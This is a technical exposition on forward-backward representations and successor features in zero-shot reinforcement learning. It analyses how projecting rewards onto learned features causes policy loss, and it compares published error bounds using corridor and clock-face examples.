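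Corollary 2 of Zheng and colleagues states that if $d$ is below the number of state-action pairs, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal Q-values. Scaling up a reward is enough to produce such errors. For any reward uncorrelated with $B$, FB predicts a value of zero everywhere, so multiplying the reward by a million also multiplies the error by a million. The corollary is therefore compatible with the earlier guarantee, whose bound also grows with $\|r\|_\infty$. The corollary also concerns only predicted values, and the clock-face example showed that a badly fitted reward can still lead to the right policy.

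### A test for convergence

Since rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy the same, it should not change where that policy goes either. Zheng and colleagues turn this into a property of exact representations (Proposition 2). For any $\nu > 0$ and any $\xi$,

$$F(s,a,z_{\nu r + \xi}) = F(s,a,z_r).$$

An $F$ that violates this cannot be exact, whereas an $F$ that satisfies it may still be wrong.

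The projection alone can make the property fail. Suppose a corridor agent has the cell number $x$ as its only feature, with uniform data. The reward $-x$ lies in the feature's span, and the agent correctly goes to cell 0 and stays there. Adding 5 to the reward in every cell leaves the best plan unchanged, but it changes the slope of the projected reward from −1 to 0.67, so the agent walks to cell 4. This happens because the constant lies outside the span, and the regression fits it with a positive slope. Including a constant among the features prevents this particular failure.

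To see whether FB training reaches an exact solution, Zheng and colleagues used an environment with three states and three actions. From the starting state, action $i$ leads to state $i$. The other two states are absorbing, so the agent can never leave them. They calculated the successor measures analytically, so limited data cannot explain any remaining error. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the successor-measure density had levelled off at 0.04. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the learned and optimal policies was 0.01. The error on the rescaling test was 0.0001.

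The FB agent thus did not converge, although a divergence of 0.01 is small and its policies were close to optimal. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a circular dependency. $F$ defines the policies, and the policies determine the successor measures that $F$ has to match. For a single fixed policy, each update of this kind brings any two candidate solutions closer by a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to one solution. Zheng and colleagues prove that FB's update lacks this property (Proposition 3). The standard proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply to FB, but FB might still converge, and they leave the question open.

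### One-step FB

The alternative, one-step FB, avoids the circularity by learning $F_\beta(s,a)$ and $B_\beta(x)$ only for the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, which produced the data. This requires only two changes to the FB algorithm: $F$ no longer receives $z$ as input, and the next action in the loss comes from the data instead of from $\pi_z$. A separate policy then learns, for many values of $z$, to choose actions with a high $F_\beta(s,a)^\top z$. With continuous actions, an extra term keeps its choices close to the recorded actions.

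In the three-state environment, one-step FB's errors all fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps. The claim that it converges with errors $10^5$ times smaller than FB's comes from this result. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods have different targets. FB's errors measure its distance from a family of optimal policies, while one-step FB's errors measure its distance from the successor measure of one fixed policy, which is much easier to learn.

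One-step FB still projects the reward. Its task vector $z = \mathbb{E}_\rho[B_\beta\, r]$ has $d$ entries and is zero for any reward uncorrelated with $B_\beta$. The regression argument above also applies to a single policy, so a well-fitted $F_\beta^\top z$ is the behaviour policy's Q-function for the projected reward.

The method also gives up optimality for that projected reward. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that it improves the behaviour policy by one step, with no guarantee beyond that. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the episode, while another leads to a state where the right choice earns 10 and every other choice earns nothing. If the behaviour policy makes the right choice 5% of the time, the second action is worth only 0.5 under that policy (ignoring the discount), so one-step FB chooses the first action.

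Even so, it did better than FB on standard tests. Zheng and colleagues compared the two in ten simulated domains covering locomotion, mazes and object manipulation, and report an average improvement of 24% in zero-shot performance. Their results table instead lists a factor of 1.4 over FB, which matches the mean of the ten per-domain ratios, so the 24% must come from a different average or comparison. The gains are uneven. On the four-legged robot, the score rose from 246 to 645, and without that domain the mean ratio drops to about 1.3. On the walker, the score fell from 400 to 379.

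These results suggest that unstable training lowers FB's performance considerably in such domains, possibly by more than shallow optimisation lowers one-step FB's. They provide little evidence about how much the projection lowers performance, because the two methods learn different features and so project the reward onto different spans.

### Two ways to count the same error

Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that FB has no reward error, which seems to contradict all this. Their reason is that FB never assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Their bound for universal successor features contains the residual, which they count as reward error. Their bound for FB (Theorem 6.3) instead contains the factorisation defect $m^\pi - F^\top B$ for the best available $F$ and $B$, which they class as inference error, plus terms for how far the learned networks fall short of that best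 pair. They add that the defect and the linearisation error of successor features are conceptually distinct but closely related.

For a well-fitted $F$, the relation is an equality. Write $\hat m$ for $F^\top B$, which is then the projection of $m$ onto the span of $B$. The error in the value that FB predicts for the supplied reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[m\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat m\,r] = \mathbb{E}_\rho[(m-\hat m)\,r] = \mathbb{E}_\rho[m\,(r-\hat r)].$$

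The middle expression applies the defect to the whole reward, and the last applies the true successor measure to the residual. The two are equal because $m - \hat m$ and $r - \hat r$ are both perpendicular to every feature, so both reduce to $\mathbb{E}_\rho[(m-\hat m)(r-\hat r)]$.

The original corridor, where cell 4 holds 1% of the data, gives a numerical example of this. The agent starts in cell 3, steps to cell 4 and stays there. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and $B = (1,x)$.

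| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True discounted visits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Visits according to $F^\top B$ | −4.7 | 0 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Supplied reward $r$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Projected reward $\hat r$ | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.81 | 3.71 |

The true visits times the supplied reward give the actual return, −10. The true visits times the projected reward give 37.1, as do the approximate visits times the supplied reward. We can therefore attribute the prediction error of 47.1 to either the projected reward or the approximate visits. The agent goes to the same cell in both cases.

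The table also contains a negative number of visits, which is impossible for a real successor measure. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) reports many negative values and enormous values in trained FB agents on walking tasks. It attributes them to networks with too little expressive power, a loss that barely constrains the scale, and errors on actions absent from the data. The corridor shows that some negative values would appear even with perfect fitting, because a low-rank approximation of non-negative numbers can go below zero. The enormous values are better evidence of poor training, and where training is poor, the equality above no longer holds exactly.

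The two descriptions lead to different bounds, and neither is always better. The defect is fixed before a reward is supplied, so a bound based on it can cover all bounded rewards, but it overestimates the possible loss for rewards inside the span. If the supplied reward in the corridor is $x$, the approximate visits are as wrong as before, but their errors cancel and the predicted return is the correct value, 40. The residual is zero, which correctly indicates no loss. The residual is more useful for determining which reward an agent pursues, and Touati and Ollivier prove a bound in terms of it for FB as well.

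Di Ventura and colleagues measured their error terms in Four Rooms, a grid world with 104 states, four actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, which is small enough to calculate the optimal policies and successor measures directly. The successor-feature methods used features that each mark one block of the grid. For FB, they took $B$ to be the $d$ directions that best capture the successor measures of the training policies. They then increased $d$.

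- For both successor-feature methods, the reward error fell to zero as the blocks shrank towards single cells.
- For FB, the inference error was the largest term, and it fell as $d$ grew.
- For universal successor features and FB, the approximation error grew with $d$, since one model had to cover a larger space of tasks.

The totals stayed similar in size across methods, and Di Ventura and colleagues conclude that each method only trades one source of error for another. FB had no reward error here by definition, because they leave that term out of its bound. The experiment also did not give both kinds of method the same features. Touati and Ollivier had shown that when the features are the same, FB chooses the same policies as universal successor features built on $B$, provided the reward is modeled linearly on $B$ and $F$ is fully fitted.

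Raising $d$ is the obvious way to shrink the residual, so the growth of the approximation error matters. Bendib and colleagues identify one reason raising $d$ might hurt performance. Pretraining usually draws task vectors at random from all directions. They show that the variance in return between policies, averaged over such tasks, equals $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \lambda_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ measure how widely the policies' accumulated features spread in each direction. The environment limits that spread, so the differences in return between good and bad policies shrink as $d$ grows, until training noise can hide them. When the task vectors were drawn from recorded trajectories instead, zero-shot performance improved by 20% on average, with no change to how the features were learned.

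## How much return the residual can cost

Starting in cell 3 of the corridor, the agent earned −10, but it would have earned 30 by staying put. On the clock face, the agent lost no return, even though the projected reward fitted the supplied reward much worse than in the corridor. The same identity about returns explains both results.

### Splitting the return

Write $V^\pi_f$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on a reward $f$ from a given starting state. For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward, so $r = \hat r + e$ gives

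$$V^\pi_r = V^\pi_{\hat r} + V^\pi_e.$$

Pretraining only optimises the first term. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is optimal for the projected reward $\hat r$, and $\pi^*$ the policy that is optimal for the supplied reward $r$. The agent's loss is

$$V^{\pi^*}_r - V^{\hat\pi}_r = \big(V^{\pi^*}_{\hat r} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat r}\big) + \big(V^{\pi^*}_e - V^{\hat\pi}_e\big).$$

No policy has a higher return on $\hat r$ than $\hat\pi$, so the first bracket is never positive. The loss is therefore at most the second bracket, which is the return of $\pi^*$ on the residual minus that of $\hat\pi$.

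In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in cell 3 earns 28.1 on the projected reward and 1.9 on the residual. Moving to cell 4 earns 37.1 on the projected reward and −47.1 on the residual. The brackets are therefore −9.0 for the projected reward and 49.0 for the residual, which add up to the loss of 40.

The agent seeks states where $\hat r = r - e$ is high, and $\hat r$ can be high either because the supplied reward $r$ is high or because the regression overestimated it. Optimising $\hat r$ therefore tends to lead the agent towards states where the reward was overestimated.

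### A bound from the largest residual

Let $\|e\|_\infty$ be the largest absolute residual in any state. The discounted steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so any policy's return on $e$ lies between $-\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ and $\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Two policies can differ by at most the width of this interval, which gives

$$V^{\pi^*}_r - V^{\hat\pi}_r \le \frac{2\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

Barreto and colleagues prove this as a lemma for any two rewards in the same environment. If the rewards differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, the best achievable values differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and so do the values of any fixed policy under the two rewards. Adding these two bounds gives the factor of 2.

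No smaller constant works in general. Suppose the agent must choose between two rooms that it can never leave. The reward is $\delta$ in one and $-\delta$ in the other, but the projected reward is 0 in both. The agent is indifferent, so it may pick the bad room, and its return is then exactly $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ lower than in the good room.

For the corridor, the bound is 94.3. But the rewards there run from −1 to 3, so even the worst possible policy loses only 40 from cell 3. In general, no policy can lose more than the range of the reward divided by $1-\gamma$. The bound is therefore informative only if the largest residual is less than half the range of the reward, whatever the discount factor. Sparse rewards often don't meet this condition. For example, the clock-face reward runs from 0 to 1, and its projection misses the peak by 0.83.

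The bound also increases with constant errors, even though they affect all policies equally. Replacing $2\|e\|_\infty$ with the gap between the largest and smallest residual fixes this and lowers the corridor's bound to 49.0.

### A bound from the average residual

Least squares minimises the average squared residual, not the largest one, so the natural question is how much protection a small average gives.

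The normalised occupancy $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, which is the successor measure multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Multiplying and dividing by the data distribution $\rho$ gives

$$V^\pi_e = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,e(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\frac{d^\pi}{\rho}\,e\Big].$$

This needs data from every state that the policy visits. With $\|f\|_\rho = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\rho[f^2]}$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

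$$\big|V^\pi_e\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac{d^\pi}{\rho}\Big\|_\rho\,\|e\|_\rho.$$

The last factor is the root-mean-square residual, which the regression minimizes. The factor before it measures how much the policy's state distribution differs from that of the data. It is 1 if the policy visits states as often as they occur in the data, and it grows as the policy spends more time in states that are rare in the data. For a policy that stays in one state, it is $1/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is that state's share of the data.

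The root-mean-square residual in the corridor is 0.49. A policy that visits cells in the same proportions as the data could gain or lose at most 4.9 in return from the residual. For the policy that stays in cell 3, the occupancy factor is 2.0 and the bound is 9.8. For the policy that stays in cell 4, which has 1% of the data, the factor is 10 and the bound is 48.6. This policy's actual return from the residual is −47.1, close in magnitude to the bound, because the residual is −4.71 at every step, almost ten times the root-mean-square value.

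If cell 4 has only 0.1% of the data, the root-mean-square residual falls to 0.16, but the occupancy factor rises to 31.6. The agent's return on the residual gets slightly worse, at −49.7, and its loss is still 40. A state with a share $p$ of the data can have a residual as large as $\|e\|_\rho/\sqrt p$, so this limit is looser for states with less data.

The same argument bounds the loss directly:

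$$V^{\pi^*}_r - V^{\hat\pi}_r \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi^*}-d^{\hat\pi}}{\rho}\Big\|_\rho\,\|e\|_\rho.$$

For the corridor, this gives 49.5. If cell 4 had no data instead of the original 1%, the bound would be infinite.

### What the published bounds add

The guarantees in the literature mostly use the largest residual, and they add terms for other kinds of error. For a library of stored policies, Barreto and colleagues first proved a bound that assumes the new reward lies inside the span. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), drops that assumption. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, state the result as

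$$\|Q^*_r - Q^\pi_r\|_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r - r_i\|_\infty + \min_j \|r_i - r_j\|_\infty + \epsilon\Big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward inside the span that replaces $r$, and the $r_j$ are the rewards for which the agent has stored policies. The residual is $\|r-r_i\|_\infty$, and only better features can remove it. The distance from $r_i$ to the nearest $r_j$ shrinks as the agent stores more policies. The error in the learned values is $\epsilon$, which better training can reduce.

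Reinke and Alameda-Pineda give the bell curve $\exp(-(\phi-a)^2)$, which favors feature values near $a$, as an example of a reward that could produce a large error. In the corridor with uniform data and the peak at cell 2, the straight-line fit is flat at 0.35 and misses the peak by 0.65. Because the fit is flat, all policies have the same return under it. The residual term alone contributes 12.9 to the bound, while the largest loss any policy could have is less than 10.

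Reinke and Alameda-Pineda describe $r_i$ as the closest reward in the span, by which they mean the one with the smallest maximum error, whereas least squares minimizes the average squared error. The two criteria can select very different rewards. In the original corridor, the straight line with the smallest maximum error is $1.875 - 0.25x$, which is never off by more than 1.875. It slopes downwards, so an agent that starts in cell 3 walks to cell 0 and gets a return of 2.9. This is 27.1 below the best return but better than the −10 obtained with least squares, and the bound falls from 94.3 to 37.5.

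Universal successor features hold a policy for every task vector, so the distance to the nearest stored reward disappears. Theorem 6.2 of Di Ventura and colleagues reads

$$\|Q^*_r - Q^\pi_r\|_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\|r - \phi^\top z\|_\infty + \|z\|\,\|\psi - \tilde\psi\|_\infty,$$

where $\psi$ are the true successor features of the policy that is optimal for $\phi^\top z$, and $\tilde\psi$ are the learned ones. The first term is the bound derived above. The second covers imperfect pretraining, and its constant is too small.

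A machine with two buttons gives a counterexample. The buttons give rewards of 1 and 0.9 per press, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The single feature is the reward itself, so the reward is in the span and the residual is zero. The true successor features are 10 for the first button and 9.9 for the second. Suppose the network learns 9.94 and 9.96. Each is off by 0.06, but the agent presses the worse button every time. Measured as in the theorem, with the first press fixed, it loses 0.9, while the formula gives a bound of 0.06. The mistake repeats at every step, so the second term needs a factor of about $2/(1-\gamma)$ as well. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a factor, $3/(1-\gamma)$, in its bound for the same kind of error.

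Di Ventura and colleagues also show that in a finite environment the Euclidean length of the residual, the square root of its summed squares, can replace the largest residual in the bound. This gives least squares some justification, because with uniform sampling it minimises that length. The resulting bound is weaker, since the Euclidean length is never smaller than the largest entry and grows with the number of states. In a grid of 104 states, a residual with a root-mean-square of 0.1 has a Euclidean length of 1.02. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss bound is then 40.8, although rewards between 0 and 1 can never yield a return above 20.

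Theorem 4.1 of Tu and colleagues takes the agent's behaviour into account:

$$V^{\pi^*}_r - V^{\hat\pi}_r \le \|\Delta M\|_1\,\|e\|_\infty.$$

For each starting state, sum the absolute differences between the successor measures of $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ over all future states; $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is the largest of these sums. Each successor measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem's bound is therefore never weaker than the bound from the largest residual, and it is stronger whenever the two policies share part of their paths from every start. In the corridor the two bounds are equal, because from cell 3 one policy's future states are all cell 3 and the other's are all cell 4.

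The proof first derives a tighter bound, which multiplies the difference in visits to each state by the residual in that state. This bound is the second bracket of the decomposition and equals 49.0 in the corridor. The last step replaces every residual with the largest one, which nearly doubles the bound. In practice, nobody can compute either bound at test time, because both require the optimal policy for the supplied reward. Tu and colleagues use the theorem to motivate a different way of fitting the task vector, but they do not claim that their method minimises the bound.

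### Residuals that do no harm

A constant residual does not change the agent's choices, unless the agent can end an episode early and so avoid later rewards. A residual that only rescales the reward is also harmless. If $\hat r = 0.1\,r$, nine-tenths of the supplied reward is residual, but the policy is still optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell identified a broader class in 1999. In potential-based shaping, a designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path, the additions cancel in pairs:

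$$\sum_{t\ge0} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total added reward depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy. There is also a proof that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Engineers use shaping to give an agent hints about progress without changing what it should eventually do.

A residual of this form would be harmless too. But a shaping term in the supplied reward does not guarantee a shaping term in the residual, because the regression fits the shaping term along with the rest of the reward. Suppose a user wants a corridor agent to go right and supplies a reward of $0.05x'$, where $x'$ is the cell it reaches. To encourage progress, the user adds shaping with $\Phi(x) = x$, which is $0.9x' - x$. If every labelled transition is a step to the right, then $x = x' - 1$ and the total reward on these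 data is $1 - 0.05x'$. An agent with the features 1 and $x'$ fits this reward exactly and then walks left, although the same shaping term would have been safe in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The direction of an error can also make it harmless. With the original data, the reward 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 leaves a residual of 5.66 in cell 4, larger than the 4.71 that ruined the earlier task. The residual function is the earlier one multiplied by −1.2, so the regression now underestimates the best cell instead of overestimating the worst, and the agent still goes to the best cell.

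Finally, a residual can be too small to reverse any choice. Suppose that in every state the best action for $\hat r$ has a value at least $g$ higher than any other action. Replacing $\hat r$ with $r$ moves each optimal value by at most $\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking survives if

$$\frac{2\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma} < g.$$

The loss is then exactly zero. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, as the 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 example shows.

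### Small residuals that do a lot of harm

A residual that is small in every state can reduce return by only a small absolute amount, but that may be all the return available in the task. Suppose a goal is 50 steps away and gives a reward of 1 per step from arrival onwards, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Discounting reduces its value at the start to 0.057. Suppose also that the projected reward is right everywhere except at the starting state, where it is 0.01 instead of 0. Staying there for ever then appears to be worth 0.1, so the agent never leaves and receives no true reward. The loss of 0.057 is within the bound of 0.2, but the bound does not show that an error of 1% of the goal reward can lose all the available return.

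A residual that is small only on average can reduce return far more than one that is small everywhere, because it can still be large in rare states. Suppose a state that makes up one millionth of the data carries a penalty of 1,000 that the features cannot express. Leaving the penalty out adds only about 1 to the root-mean-square residual. But if the rest of the reward makes that state look attractive, the agent goes there and incurs the penalty at every step it stays. This is a particular risk for safety penalties, because data collected by a careful operator contain few of the states the penalties are meant to rule out.

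### How loose the bounds are

The table shows the bounds applied to the two running examples with $\gamma = 0.9$. On the clock face, the agent starts at nine o'clock, and both routes to three o'clock are equally short. The agent goes the opposite way from the optimal policy for the supplied reward.

| | Corridor, from cell 3 | Clock face, from nine o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 40 | 0 |
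| Difference in return on the residual | 49.0 | 0 |
| Bound from the average residual and occupancies | 49.5 | 2.4 |
| Theorem 4.1 of Tu and colleagues | 94.3 | 6.8 |
| Bound from the largest residual | 94.3 | 16.7 |
| Largest loss any policy could have | 40 | 5.9 |

In both cases, the bounds from Theorem 4.1 and from the largest residual exceed the largest possible loss, so neither rules out even the worst policy. The bound that uses occupancies is tighter and clearly separates the two cases, but it requires the occupancies of both policies, and anyone who has those can calculate the loss directly.

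A policy can also do well without matching the optimal policy's successor measure. On the clock face, the two routes earn equal returns but visit different hours, so $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is far from zero. Di Ventura and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their Four Rooms grid, where many paths tie for shortest, so they measured the approximation error in values instead of in successor features.

Experiments with trained agents support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of HILP, a successor-feature method that places states in a space where distances reflect travel time. The task was to make a simulated two-legged walker stand. One version received joint positions and velocities, another received camera images, and the third received images through an encoder trained to pick out the parts that matter for movement. All three predicted rewards that ranked recorded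 trajectories in nearly the right order, but the plain image version earned a lower return, and its predicted values tracked the true returns less well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the images damaged the successor features and left the base features nearly intact. The result covers only one task, and a good ranking of whole trajectories could still hide errors in rare states, but it is direct evidence that an agent can behave poorly even when the reward fit is adequate.

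A higher return doesn't require a smaller residual. The task vectors that Tu and colleagues propose gave higher returns than least squares on most of the locomotion and humanoid tasks, even though their average squared residual on the same labelled states cannot be smaller.

Even knowing the residual exactly is not enough to determine how much return the agent loses. The corridor agent whose only feature is the cell number $x$ walks to cell 4 on both the reward $5 - x$ and the reward $5 + x$. Both rewards leave the same residual, $5 - 1.67x$, because the regression misfits only the constant. Walking to cell 4 is optimal for $5 + x$, but on $5 - x$ an agent that starts in cell 0 earns 15.6 when it could have earned 50 by staying there.

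## Which parts of a reward the features keep and which they lose

The corridor and clock-face agents had hand-picked features. A trained agent learns its features during pretraining, before any reward exists, and those features determine which differences between rewards can affect the policy. The most successful methods favour functions that change slowly as the agent moves around, so they capture less of the functions that change quickly from one step to the next.

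### Why long-term prediction favours slow patterns

Suppose an agent on the 12-hour clock face stays put, moves one hour forward or moves one hour back at each step, each with probability one third. Take any function of the hour, and replace its value at each hour with its expected value one step later. A wave that rises and falls once around the clock keeps its shape but shrinks to 91% of its height. A wave with two cycles shrinks to 67%. A pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 shrinks to a third and changes sign, because two of the three hours within reach have the opposite value.

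A function that an operation only rescales is called an eigenfunction, and the scale factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Looking $t$ steps ahead rescales the pattern by $\lambda^t$. The successor measure adds up all these steps with discounting, so it multiplies the pattern by

$$1 + \gamma\lambda + \gamma^2\lambda^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is 10 for a constant, 5.5 for the wave with one cycle, 2.5 for two cycles and 0.8 for the alternating pattern. The wandering agent's successor measure is a 12-by-12 table, and a model with $d$ features can reproduce only $d$ of these patterns. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the approximation with the smallest squared error keeps the patterns with the largest factors. Five features would cover the constant and the waves with one or two cycles, which account for 96% of the sum of the table's squared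 entries. Learning the remaining seven patterns would therefore reduce the error only slightly, although a reward may depend on them as much as on the first five.

The literature usually describes this in terms of the Laplacian, $\Delta = \mathrm{Id} - \gamma P$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves a function unchanged and $P$ gives its expected value one step later. The successor measure is the inverse of $\Delta$, so the slowest patterns have the smallest eigenvalues of $\Delta$ and are called low-frequency. Frequency here is relative to the agent's steps, not physical distance. Two points on either side of a wall may be a few centimetres apart but many steps apart, so a low-frequency function can take very different values at them. When Touati and Ollivier plotted the learned maps $F$ and $B$ for a maze, states on opposite sides of a wall appeared far apart.

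They apply the argument to FB cautiously, because all policies share the same $B$ but each has its own successor measure, so no single set of eigenfunctions fits them all. They say only that FB will "presumably" learn spatially smooth rewards first and that it may blur local details.

Touati and colleagues explain why these methods compress the long-term future rather than the next step. In a physical system, the next state is almost the same as the current one, so slow and moderately fast patterns all have eigenvalues close to 1 under a one-step model. This leaves little basis for deciding which patterns a low-rank approximation should keep. Over many steps, the faster patterns die out and the differences become clear.

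### What more features did in the first experiments

Touati and Ollivier's first FB experiments show the blurring. In one test, the agent moved through an 11 by 11 grid divided into four rooms and earned a reward only in the exact goal cell. They scored each policy by its return as a share of the best possible return, averaged over all starting cells. Performance dropped with 25 features, and the agent often stopped right next to its goal. The predicted values formed a broad smear around the goal at $d = 25$ and a much sharper peak at $d = 75$, which is still fewer than one feature per cell.

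The clock face shows how this can happen. With three features, a constant and the two waves with one cycle, a reward of 1 at three o'clock becomes 0.25 there and 0.23 at two and four o'clock. An agent that stops an hour short loses all of the real reward but only 9% of the projected one. With five features, it loses 25% of the projected reward. A perfectly trained agent would still go to the peak, but a small training error can outweigh differences this small. Touati and Ollivier also evaluated the maze agents with randomised policies, which choose between actions of similar value almost at random, so a flat peak probably made it harder to stop in the right cell.

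In the other environments (a continuous maze, the simulated robot arm FetchReach, and Ms. Pac-Man), the agent only had to come within some distance of the goal. Success in FetchReach and Ms. Pac-Man rose consistently with the number of features, and the best FB version matched a standard method trained specifically to reach goals. In Ms. Pac-Man, that method failed completely until Touati and Ollivier added hindsight replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever place the agent did reach. FB worked without hindsight replay and learned faster.

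The Ms. Pac-Man comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of features, though. The versions with 50 and 100 features trained for 200 rounds instead of 800, and the 100-feature version used a lower learning rate. All the results come from three random seeds. They fit the explanation that more features preserve more of the reward, but the maze gives the clearest evidence because the value map and the agent's behaviour changed together.

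In the Four Rooms study by Di Ventura and colleagues, the approximation error grew with the number of features, $d$. Fitting the task vector by least squares can also fail when $d$ is large.

### A penalty that moves the goal

A small forbidden region is harder to represent than a goal, because the agent must keep the penalty separate from nearby rewards. Suppose the clock-face agent has the same three features and starts at noon. It earns 1 per step at three o'clock and −5 per step at one o'clock, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The best plan is to go counterclockwise to three o'clock, which takes nine steps and gives a return of 4.3. Going clockwise through one o'clock would give 3.1.

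The projected reward is a single wave plus a constant, so it has only one peak. The penalty pushes this peak away from one o'clock and past the goal. The agent takes the shorter route to the peak, walking counterclockwise from noon to seven o'clock, and stays there. It avoids the forbidden hour but earns nothing.

Changing the penalty does not help:

- Below about 0.27, the agent walks through the forbidden hour and stops at the goal.
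- Between 0.27 and 2, it walks through the forbidden hour and then overshoots the goal. With a penalty of 1, it stops at five o'clock.
- Above 2, it goes the other way round and stops before it reaches the goal.

No penalty, whatever its size, makes the agent go the long way round to three o'clock. Adding the two waves with two cycles to the features does not solve the problem either. With the original penalty of 5, the agent then stops at nine o'clock, where the fitted reward has a false bump of 0.5.

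Touati and Ollivier got FB agents to avoid forbidden regions that were added after pretraining. They published successful paths in mazes and in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent took a detour because a monster appeared on the best route. The paths show that such tasks are possible with enough features. But they are individual examples without a failure rate, so they don't show how often a penalty gets lost or how small a region the agents could reliably avoid.

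### Which features are worth having

Low-rank training keeps whatever helps to predict the future. In his paper on features, Ollivier instead asks which features lead to the highest return. To make the question tractable, he keeps every policy close to a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically the one that collected the data. He penalizes the agent by $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution over actions and that of $\pi_0$. His results hold for large $T$, with an error of order $1/T^2$.

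Let $Q$ be the Q-function of $\pi_0$ for the supplied reward, and $\hat Q$ the estimate that the agent gets from the projected reward. The agent then makes the actions with high $\hat Q$ somewhat more likely than they are under $\pi_0$. Ollivier's Theorem 2 gives its return $G$, with the penalty included, as

$$G \approx G_0 + \frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\Big(\|Q\|_A^2 - \|\hat Q - Q\|_A^2\Big),$$

where $G_0$ is the return of $\pi_0$ itself. The advantage norm $\|f\|_A$ measures how much $f$ varies between actions in the same state. To compute its square, subtract from $f(s,a)$ its average over the actions that $\pi_0$ takes in $s$, square the difference, and average over the data.

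The difference $Q - \hat Q$ is the Q-function of the residual, so in this setting a residual lowers return only to the extent that it changes how actions compare. Constant residuals and shaping terms are harmless here too, because their Q-functions are the same for every action in a state.

This gives a criterion for choosing features. A feature is valuable if a reward of that shape has a large advantage norm compared with its own size. Ollivier proves that the $d$ best features are the $d$ independent directions with the highest ratio (Corollary 9). The same features are best for three families of random rewards:

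- white noise over states and actions
- a single goal drawn at random from the data
- scattered rewards, with a random number of goals that have random sizes and signs.

The agreement, which he calls surprising because the rewards look so different, arises because the gain at this level of approximation depends only on the average product of the rewards at each pair of points. These average products are the same for white noise and random goals. Those for scattered rewards differ only by a scale factor and a constant, and the constant contributes no advantage. The agreement does not mean that the same features would suit rewards that people write, because rewards that are typically similar at neighbouring states have different average products.

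On the clock face, suppose the reward depends on the hour the agent reaches and $\pi_0$ is the random walk. The criterion then has a simple form for a wave with eigenvalue $\lambda$:

$$\frac{1-\lambda^2}{(1-\gamma\lambda)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how much the wave differs between the three reachable hours, and the denominator accounts for how it accumulates over time. The table compares this ratio with the factor from the successor measure.

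| Cycles around the clock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor in the successor measure, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 10.00 | 5.54 | 2.50 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Value as a feature, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0 | 17.62 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Value as a feature, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0 | 5.24 | 3.47 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Value as a feature, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
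| Value as a feature, $\gamma = 0$ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The preference for low frequencies is right for a far-sighted agent, except for the constant, which has the largest factor in the successor measure but doesn't help the agent choose actions. The preference is wrong for a short-sighted agent: with $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters, so the agent must compare the places it can reach in one step, and a wave with one cycle has nearly the same value at all of them.

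Ollivier proves both limits for deterministic environments. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best features are long-range patterns, the eigenfunctions of $\Delta^{-1} + (\Delta^{-1})^*$ with the largest eigenvalues, where the star denotes the same operator for time-reversed movement. At $\gamma = 0$, they are short-range patterns, the eigenfunctions of $P^*P$ with the smallest eigenvalues. The result at $\gamma = 0$ depends on allowing the reward to differ between actions.

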